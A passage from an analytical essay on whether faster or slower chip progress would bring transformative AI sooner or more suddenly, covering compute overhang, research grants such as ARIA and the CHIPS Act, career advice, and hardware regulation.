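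OpenAI has also stopped expecting AGI to come in one dramatic moment and now expects it to come through steady improvements, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. On that view, there is no single day when the software appears, so overhang is less of a worry. Meanwhile, the company has kept acquiring compute. Lovely later wrote that it had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

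### Yudkowsky and Soares's objections

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that building superintelligence soon would probably kill everyone. They reject the case for hurrying in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They first argue that progress can be sudden even without an overhang. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next, but far too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find much better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterwards there could be a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

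They support this by comparing a data centre, which uses about as much power as a small city, with a person, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one data centre can run many copies of an AI. Still, the objection is serious. If better algorithms cut *c* by a factor of 1,000, *N* rises a thousandfold even if people have carefully avoided an overhang. A smaller stock of chips still limits the total, since half as much compute runs half as many copies.

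Their other technical objection is that training a model can take far more compute than running it, and once training ends, the same machines can run copies of the model. Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, in 100 days. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the finished model, so the machines could in principle process 90 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about ten million a second. That is enough to run a million copies at ten tokens a second each. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the machines could run 100,000 copies.

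This overhang arises because training an AI takes more computing power than running a copy of it, so it would exist even if AI were built early rather than after a late breakthrough. Slower hardware progress would do little to reduce it unless developers responded by training on fewer machines for longer. For example, if they trained for 200 days on half as many machines, they could then run only half as many copies on those machines.

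Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that encountering increasingly smart AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to build safe ones. They think nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and Soares has argued that part of that work has to be done one step after another. They call Altman's 2023 argument an excuse and say his later rush to build hardware showed it was insincere, though whether he believed the argument doesn't affect whether it is correct.

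### Would chips keep piling up during a delay?

The mechanism also assumes that hardware keeps improving while AI does not. That is doubtful if the delay comes from governments restricting AI, because chip-makers invest when they expect sales. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only one for Google's TPU chips, so restricting AI would probably slow progress in both.

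If a five-year pause cut the growth of compute from twofold to 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow 3.7-fold during the pause instead of 32-fold. Demand for compute might fall less if the pause covered only training new models, because people would keep using the old ones. In the case that worried Shulman and Sandberg, demand wouldn't fall at all if existing AI products sold well while researchers searched for a missing idea.

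AI Impacts looked for past cases in which something external, such as a war or a ban, stopped progress in a technology while an important input to it kept improving, and the technology then advanced rapidly once the obstacle was gone. It searched 21 case studies of its own and a database of 135 technologies, several hundred graphs in all, and found no good example.

| Case | What happened | Why it is a poor match |
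|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Progress stopped in 1939, then jumped for two years from 1963 with jet engines | It fell short of the old trend and soon stopped again |
| Optical cables | Progress paused, then caught up with the trend | The next design needed three changes at once, so the cause was internal |
| Particle accelerators | Slow periods alternated with fast ones | Old designs ran out and new ones replaced them |
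| Alcohol under US Prohibition | People drank less after the ban than before it | There are no good data on production costs |

The land speed record comes closest to an example of stored-up progress causing an abrupt jump. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the Second World War, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. Few people spend much money on record-breaking cars, however. If the technology had been more valuable, someone would probably have found a way to use a jet engine sooner.

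A reader suggested, as a possible example, the naval treaty that major powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s, which nearly stopped battleship construction until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft improved in the meantime, and the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly during the Second World War. In the discussion of the article, its author reported that total tonnage figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for those of the other great powers. A naval historian then persuaded him that the figures were too unreliable to use. The war is also enough to explain the American building programme.

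AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhangs might be rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When American scientists ended a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA in 1975, for instance, they replaced it with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also leave a banned field, and the workers are slow to return. The article concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a lower one.

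This is decent evidence about temporary bans but weaker evidence about late breakthroughs. AI Impacts was interested in policy, so it excluded pauses with internal causes, which would include a missing idea in software. Progress in optical cables did stall on a hard problem and then catch up quickly, but the jump came from better design, not from a stock of cheap inputs. AI may also be unusual. As one reader told AI Impacts, progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause.

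AI's history suggests that people can use up an overhang gradually. Lovely wrote in 2024 that the compute used to train AI models had grown about a hundred-millionfold since 2010. At the rate in Epoch AI's earlier study of GPUs, the amount of computation a dollar buys grew only about 50-fold over those 14 years. Larger budgets and longer training must account for the remaining factor of about two million. The world could therefore have trained much larger models in 2010 than it did. Developers took more than a decade to catch up because they learned gradually how to use the extra compute and that it was worth paying for.

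### Whether computing power is idle today

There is little sign of a large stock of unused AI chips. In 2026, SemiAnalysis reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, even though the chip was four years old. A glut would have lowered prices, because owners could have rented out their spare H100s. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes one likely source of demand, programs such as Codex and Claude Code that break a large project into many tasks for a model to carry out. Such a project takes much more computation than answering a single question.

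Energy may be another limit. Altman has called it the binding constraint on building chips, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Finished chips that lacked electricity would be idle, but a new AI couldn't run on them until they had power.

However, chips that are already in use can still form an overhang if their owners could switch them to something else. A data centre used to answer customers' questions could be running copies of a new AI the next day, if that were worth more than serving the customers. This matters more than the shortage does, because a shortage shows only that the chips have paying uses now.

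How much computing power a developer could switch to a new AI at once depends on how much it controls. If the world's computing stock could run ten million copies of the AI, OpenAI could run 1 to 1.5 million on the 10–15% share it had at the end of 2025. To run the rest, it would have to outbid other companies for computing power or sell them access to the AI, which would take time and reveal that something had changed. Phones and office computers would add little, since most lack the memory to run a large model.

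The effect of switching also depends on what the chips were doing before. If they had been serving web pages, a new AI would add millions of capable workers where there had been none. The change would be much smaller if they had been running an AI almost as good, and people would already have had some practice living with such systems. Heavy use of AI chips today therefore makes a sudden transition less likely, provided that each new system is only a little better than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about thresholds is a reason to doubt that this will always be so. A small improvement that lets AI do research without people could matter a great deal, even if the chips were fully in use the day before.

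## What each view implies for hardware research

The delays in the earlier examples came from chips everywhere improving 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. No single funder, engineer or company can cause a change that large. People deciding what to fund, where to work or what to regulate need to know how much a little extra research changes that rate, and whether the change is large enough to matter.

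### How much research each doubling takes

Moore's law has held since the early 1970s only because companies kept putting more people to work on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts grew at a steady rate. The growth each researcher produced therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

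The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. If each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, the factor is 8. A broader count gives 26. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, mainly because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so steeply because research effort grew so quickly, which used up the easier ideas sooner.

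American chip companies spent a record $76.8 billion on research in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). LaRocca works for the industry's trade association. The world's 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to the technology site TechSpot. Nvidia spent $12.5 billion of that, and $18.5 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Governments pay for little of the research done inside the industry. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, found that companies funded $45.5 billion of the $47.4 billion that American chip manufacturers spent on research in 2021.

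### What one grant or one engineer changes

Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on chip research, and this produces a year of hardware progress. A $10 million grant adds a ten-thousandth to that spending, so it brings hardware forward by a ten-thousandth of a year, or about 53 minutes. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, brings it forward by less than three minutes for each year of work.

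Even this small lead shrinks over time, because a field that gets ahead of its trend reaches the harder problems sooner and its next steps take longer. If research productivity keeps falling as it did between 1971 and 2014, the lead halves about every ten years. Hardware also accounts for only part of AI's growth, about 14% in the earlier fast case and 30% in the slow one. The table combines the two effects and assumes that the results reach AI developers in time.

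| Extra research | Hardware comes sooner by | AI comes sooner by (fast growth) | AI comes sooner by (slow growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer for a year | 2.6 minutes | 17 seconds | 27 seconds |
| A grant of $10 million | 53 minutes | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| A programme of $7.4 billion | 27 days | 3 days | 5 days |

These figures are averages, and the effect of one more grant could be well above or below them. Because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, Bloom and colleagues assume in one check on their results that a 1% increase in research yields only 0.75% more ideas, which would cut every figure in the table by a quarter. An engineer who turns down a job at a chip company has even less effect, because the company hires someone else. But much of the $100 billion pays for chips for cars, sensors and other products that do little for AI, so a grant aimed at AI chips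 could do several times more than the average. A grant for a neglected idea will usually achieve nothing but could occasionally achieve a great deal.

### Why a few minutes can matter

About 118 people die every minute. If AI has a 90% chance of arriving safely and then saves everyone still alive, bringing it forward by nine minutes saves about 950 people in expectation, or one for every $10,500 of the grant.

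The same nine minutes can do more harm than good. In the earlier illustration based on Amodei's essay, a year of preparation lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. At that rate, nine fewer minutes of preparation raise the risk by about one in 2.3 million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 3,400 lives, and far more if future generations count.

So if the AI-timing account is right about the stakes, a grant can have an effect worth thousands of lives even if its effect on the trend is too small to notice. Because the grant is small too, it should be judged by how much good or harm it does per dollar. The calculation shows only how large the effect could be, not whether it is good. Someone who is 60% confident in the figure of 2.5 points, and puts the other 40% on preparation achieving nothing, should expect the grant to cause a net loss of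 about 1,100 lives. Someone who is only 20% confident in the figure, with the rest again on no benefit from preparation, should expect a net gain of about 270.

The direct benefits can be estimated with less uncertainty. If hardware adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in an economy of $30 trillion, a year of progress is worth $90 billion a year. A ten-thousandth of that is $9 million a year, or about $130 million in total if the benefit halves every ten years. This overstates the value of the research, because the gains also require firms to buy the new machines. Still, a grant that returned a quarter of that total would easily pay for itself.

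### What each position recommends

The table shows what each position implies for five kinds of choice. Security and verification features are parts of a chip that resist tampering or let an outsider check how the chip has been used, for example by recording the size of a training run.

| Position | General hardware research | AI chips | Energy efficiency | Security and verification | Restraint |
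|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefits matter most | Fund it, because users in every field gain | Fund them for science and medicine | Fund it, because it cuts bills and extends battery life | Fund it where theft or tampering is a problem | Oppose it, because users lose |
| AI should come later | Fund only work that does little for AI | Don't fund them, because they affect the date most | Fund it for phones and sensors, but not data centres | Fund it, because it makes limits enforceable | Support it if the delay is worth the cost |
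| AI should come sooner | Fund it, but it is a roundabout way to speed up AI | Fund them first | Fund it, because electricity limits how many chips can run | Fund it if developers need it to agree on a pause after AGI | Oppose it before AGI |
| Overall speed matters little in the long run | Fund it for the next few generations | Fund them only if safety work keeps pace | Fund it, with the same caution about data centres | Fund it, because it can change the order of events | Oppose general limits, but consider limits on AI chips |
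| A sudden transition is the main danger | Avoid adding to a stock of chips that AI could take over | Avoid large jumps in performance | Avoid large jumps here too, since they let one site run more copies | Fund it, because it helps people find and stop copies | Prefer slower chips to hurried software |

Energy efficiency is harmless in a phone or a hearing aid, but in a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, halving the energy per operation lets the owner run twice as many operations. The site may then use as much power as before, so the environmental benefit can disappear too. People who want AI later should therefore treat efficient data-centre chips much like faster ones.

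All five positions can support security and verification features, because these can do good without making chips faster. The features spread faster when the stock of chips is growing faster. If the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, as the AI 2027 scenario projects, chips with a new feature will supply about 80% of it two years after the feature becomes standard. With growth of 1.3-fold a year, they would supply only about 40%. Someone who wants slower hardware and better verification therefore has a reason to get the features into chips before the slowdown begins.

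Within general research, the views differ on which projects to fund. Some of the designs Conte and colleagues list, such as circuits that recycle part of their energy, could run today's software and help almost every user. Neuromorphic computers, which imitate the brain, are good at recognizing patterns in text, images and sound, so their main use would probably be AI. Conte and colleagues count better AI among the reasons to fund this research. A funder who wants AI to come later could still support the energy-recycling circuits for small devices and leave neuromorphic computers to others.

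### ARIA's plan to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper

*Scaling Compute*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of more than 1,000. ARIA hopes this will reduce dependence on leading-edge chip factories, improve access to an important technology and promote economic growth. The budget was £42 million at launch in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *UK looks to nature to train AI at 0.1% of the cost* (2024), and has since grown to nearly £100 million.

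Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, explains the approach. An ordinary chip adds two numbers by passing them through a series of switches. If two electric currents represent the numbers instead, joining the wires adds them at once. A grid of resistors can multiply whole tables of numbers in a similar way, which is most of a neural network's computation. The results are less exact, but neural networks can tolerate that. Bramhavar, who has directed the programme, expects the techniques to be useful later in communication systems and weather prediction.

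After consulting experts, ARIA chose to concentrate on hardware for training. Bramhavar noted that most research on AI hardware concerned running finished models, although what AI can do depends on people's ability to train it. The choice is sensible for an agency that wants more capable AI, but training is the part of hardware research that people who want AI to come later would most like to leave alone. Bramhavar's case rests on economics and engineering, and he doesn't discuss risks from advanced AI.

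At average research productivity, £100 million would bring hardware forward by about half a day. But ARIA deliberately funds work it thinks would be unlikely to happen otherwise, so the average is a poor guide. Suppose the programme has a 1% chance of reaching its goal in five years. In the slow-growth example, transformative AI was 8.2 years away and needed 10,000 times today's effective compute. Hardware a thousand times cheaper than today's would supply enough of that compute to bring AI forward to year five, if buyers could get the new machines at once. A 1% chance of gaining 3.2 years is an expected gain of about 12 days, more than a hundred times the effect at average productivity. In the fast-growth example, AI arrives before the programme succeeds, so the effect is zero.

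Some of the thousandfold reduction would happen without ARIA. AI hardware is improving so quickly that ARIA has to keep recalibrating its targets, and five years of improvement at 1.4-fold a year would make computation 5.4 times cheaper. This does not change the result of the example, but it matters to taxpayers judging what they got for their money.

A thousandfold fall in cost could also create an overhang. If it came after people had built AGI, their hardware budgets could soon pay for a thousand times as many copies. ARIA (2024) justifies the programme partly by the cost of training the largest models, more than £100 million, because that cost determines who can build AI. Cheaper hardware would let universities and small companies build it, but also the less careful projects that worried Bostrom. If good AI chips no longer needed the most advanced factories, governments would find it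 harder to control who gets them.

The programme's newer part, the Scaling Inference Lab, is about running models. ARIA has committed £50 million to it, and a government department another £20 million. The lab builds full racks of equipment, each with one unproven technology, and lets real users run AI models on them. One partner, Lumai, computes with light and claims this could cut a data centre's power use by 90%. If that is right, a site limited by its electricity supply could run ten times as much computation, so the views have different implications for this part of the programme too. Other work, such as software that predicts what a new design would cost, could also help forecasters and regulators.

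### American chip research after the CHIPS Act

The US government justifies chip research as a way to strengthen industry and secure supplies. The CHIPS Act of 2022, passed after a global chip shortage, provided $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress. Only the research money is aimed at better chips. A new factory in Arizona may protect American buyers if a war or an earthquake in Asia disrupts supplies, without improving the best available chip.

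Much of the research was to take place in a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a partnership between government and industry. The Biden administration set up a non-profit company, Natcast, to run it, and in its final week agreed to give Natcast up to $7.4 billion. The Trump administration declared the agreement void in the Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025), arguing that the Biden administration had created Natcast illegally. The department has taken over the centre and promises to run it more openly and in line with the law. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, reports that the department has cancelled $7.8 billion in research awards. The department has until August 2027 to act on three open recommendations about the programme.

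At average productivity, $7.4 billion of research brings transformative AI forward by three to five days. In the earlier illustrations, four more days of preparation lower risk by about 0.03 percentage points, while about 680,000 people die in that time. People on both sides of the argument about AI timing could therefore care a great deal about this money, though the dispute over Natcast has been about law and industrial policy.

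It is too early to say that the cancellations will slow hardware progress. The department says it is still committed to supporting chip research, and if it spends the same money on other projects, hardware may lose little. American companies also spend ten times the disputed amount every year. The loss would be greatest in early research that is too risky for any one company, which is what Conte and colleagues most wanted governments to fund.

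### Working in hardware

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, encourages hardware experts to work on AI governance. In *AI hardware*, it suggests work such as forecasting the cost of AI chips, tracing who makes and buys them, designing ways to monitor large training runs, and prototyping new security features. Its reasoning is that AI developers need specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and governments can count.

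80,000 Hours warns that such work could also do harm. It could speed up AI by making chips cheaper or more effective. Limits on access to compute could increase tension between countries or concentrate power, and monitoring could invade people's privacy or help the wrong people. The advice therefore fits the view that AI should come later, but people who mainly want events to happen in a safe order could also follow it.

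The number of people already in each field strongly supports this advice. A budget of $100 billion pays for the equivalent of 200,000 engineers at $500,000 each. In mid-2023, 80,000 Hours counted only about 10 to 20 people working full-time on compute governance out of concern about existential risk, and another 3 to 12 on hardware forecasts. These numbers have probably changed, but one more person could still make up a noticeable part of the field. However, a field may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, and 80,000 Hours admits that it is very uncertain what needs doing.

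Most people need years of study or industry work before they have much expertise to offer. Someone who spends five years at Nvidia gaining that expertise might bring AI forward by about two minutes. If each year of acceleration adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, those two minutes add about one in ten million. Later work on governance makes up for this if it improves the chance of a safe transition by more than that amount, which seems a low bar for someone good at the job. The larger danger is that the person never leaves industry. 80,000 Hours notes that industry jobs can be more appealing and pay much better, and suggests saving more than usual to be able to quit.

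Someone who holds the direct account can ignore most of these considerations and take the job at Nvidia, or one designing cheap medical sensors. Someone who wants AI sooner can do the same, but they may do more good by helping developers pause after AGI. In the earlier example, the pause improved the survival of existing people much more than getting AGI five years sooner did.

### Fathom and hardware companies that care about safety

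Some people want to build faster AI hardware to make AI safer. Fathom, also known as Fathom Computing and Fathom Radiant, is a start-up that set out to connect processors with light. Its chief executive, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as michael.andregg, says it aims for beneficial AGI and lists AI safety as a top concern. He set it up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

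*What is Fathom Radiant's theory of change?*, a question posted by a critic, asks how the company's product serves its mission to "make a difference in how safely advanced AI systems are developed and deployed". The product was a fast, low-power network that would allow models "far larger than anything yet conceived". The critic could see how this would make AI more capable, but not how it would make AI safer.

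One possible answer is that a hardware company can choose its customers. Suppose Fathom's network provided 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and the company sold it only to the most careful developer. That developer would gain about 50 days on its rivals in the fast-growth example and about three and a half months in the slow one. In the slow case, it could wait the 60 to 90 days that Amodei has proposed without falling behind. In the fast case, its lead would be slightly too short for even a 60-day wait.

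The plan could fail if the careful developer used its lead to release a better model instead of waiting, if investors pressed the company to sell to everyone, or if a competitor copied the network. Once all the developers had the technology, it would have brought AI forward by between 50 days and three and a half months, and none of them would have a lead to use for safety. Public benefit status gives the company's directors a reason to refuse a careless customer, but a competitor could still supply that customer.

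The most careful developer may not be the best one to supply with cheap computing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* describes a model in which developers trade safety against performance. Subsidising the careful developer is usually better if its competitor thinks there is almost no risk of disaster, but subsidising the competitor can be better if the competitor is only moderately less careful. One plausible reason is that a developer who can easily afford computing has less need to skimp on safety. A company like Fathom would therefore have to know a good deal about its customers to choose among them usefully.

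The critic's question is a fair test for any hardware company that claims to improve safety. To answer it well, the company would say who will get the hardware, how long others will lack it, and what the buyers have promised to do with their advantage. A company that makes chips easier to verify could give a simpler answer, because its product would still be useful for safety if every developer bought it.

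### Slowing hardware by law

Proposals to hold back hardware because of AI predate *Superintelligence* (2014). *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the writer Gwern, cites Berglas's writings of 2009 to 2012 as an earlier informal proposal. Gwern writes that a body such as the UN Security Council could withhold subsidies for hardware research, regulate it, or punish people who carry it out.

Gwern's reason for considering slower hardware progress differed from Bostrom's. Emulating a brain probably takes enormous computing power, while a cleverly designed AI might take much less, so slower hardware would make designed AI more likely to come first. Whether that is good depends on which is more dangerous. Gwern wrote that he could not make a solid enough case for intervening, and he examined only whether intervention could work. Recent AI has weakened his premise, since today's designed systems also take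 huge amounts of computing power and have arrived well before any human emulation.

Gwern thought regulation was feasible because so few companies made chips. At the time, fewer than 14 accounted for most of the world's production, and a new factory cost billions of dollars. If strict rules drove production into many small factories, chips would become more expensive, which would itself slow progress. Moore's law had lasted 60 years without any government seriously trying to stop it, and several had paid to speed it up, so its long history is poor evidence that it would survive regulation.

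Withholding subsidies is the mildest of these measures and would achieve the least, since companies pay for nearly all of their own research. A ban in one country would do more but would send some of the work abroad. According to TrendForce, 238 listed Chinese chip companies spent a record 107 billion yuan, or about $16 billion, on research in 2025. American companies spend far more, but Chinese spending would grow faster if American companies stopped. An effective limit would need at least the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to agree to it.

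Instead of restricting hardware research, a government that wants to delay AI could limit large training runs or decide who may buy and run AI chips. These measures don't affect laptops or hospital scanners, and the government can lift them quickly if they turn out to be mistaken. The best argument for restricting research as well is that it acts earliest, since a secret factory can't make a much better chip if nobody has worked out how. Restricting research would also protect a limit on training, because better hardware otherwise makes the limit cheaper to break every year.

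None of these limits would stop people from using the chips they already have. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, finds that models needing little computing power are becoming more capable and more dangerous. Developers store a model's numbers less precisely, compress the model in other ways, and have it work through a task in many steps, so small models can now do tasks that once required the largest ones. For a threat that requires only a fixed level of capability, such as AI help with a biological weapon, a halt to chip research might come too late. A halt would do more to hold back AI that still needs far more computation than anyone has.

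### Who would pay for a slowdown

A general hardware slowdown would reduce economic output as well as delay AI. The table compares the earlier estimates for a slowdown in which hardware improves by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 1.4 until transformative AI arrives. It assumes that this halves hardware's contribution to yearly economic growth, which is otherwise 0.3 percentage points.

| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
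|---|---|---|
| Length of the slowdown | 4.2 years | 9.5 years |
| Delay to transformative AI | 3 months | 16 months |
| Output lost by the end | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Output lost per month of delay | 0.2% | 0.09% |

Using restraint on hardware to delay AI loses about twice as much output per month of delay if other sources of AI progress are growing fast. Such restraint is therefore a poor emergency measure. It makes more sense as a long-term policy for a world where budgets have levelled off, but even then a limit on training could probably produce the same delay with less lost output.

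Most of the people who would be harmed by slowing hardware progress have nothing to do with advanced AI, since most chips still go to other uses. Besides the harm to poor countries, Gwern points out that many business plans depend on chips continuing to improve. Someone who favours delay for the sake of humanity as a whole has to count these losses, which begin years before anyone benefits.

Narrower rules would reduce the harm. A government could restrict work on very fast links between AI chips, or on low-precision arithmetic that doesn't benefit most software, and leave phones, sensors and ordinary processors alone. Manufacturers make many cheap embedded chips with older methods, so their prices might hardly change. But even narrow rules would affect other hardware. AI buyers now supply a large share of the industry's income, and if they bought fewer chips, companies would have less to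 spend on research that also benefits everyone else. Developers might also link large numbers of permitted chips together, which would put pressure on regulators to extend the rules to ordinary products.

Governments could also compensate the people who lose from slower hardware research. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so a levy of 1% would have raised almost $2 billion. That could have paid for many phones, laptops and medical devices in poor countries. The levy would also have slowed AI slightly by making its chips more expensive. But this compensation would not replace the better and cheaper devices that a decade of faster research might have produced.
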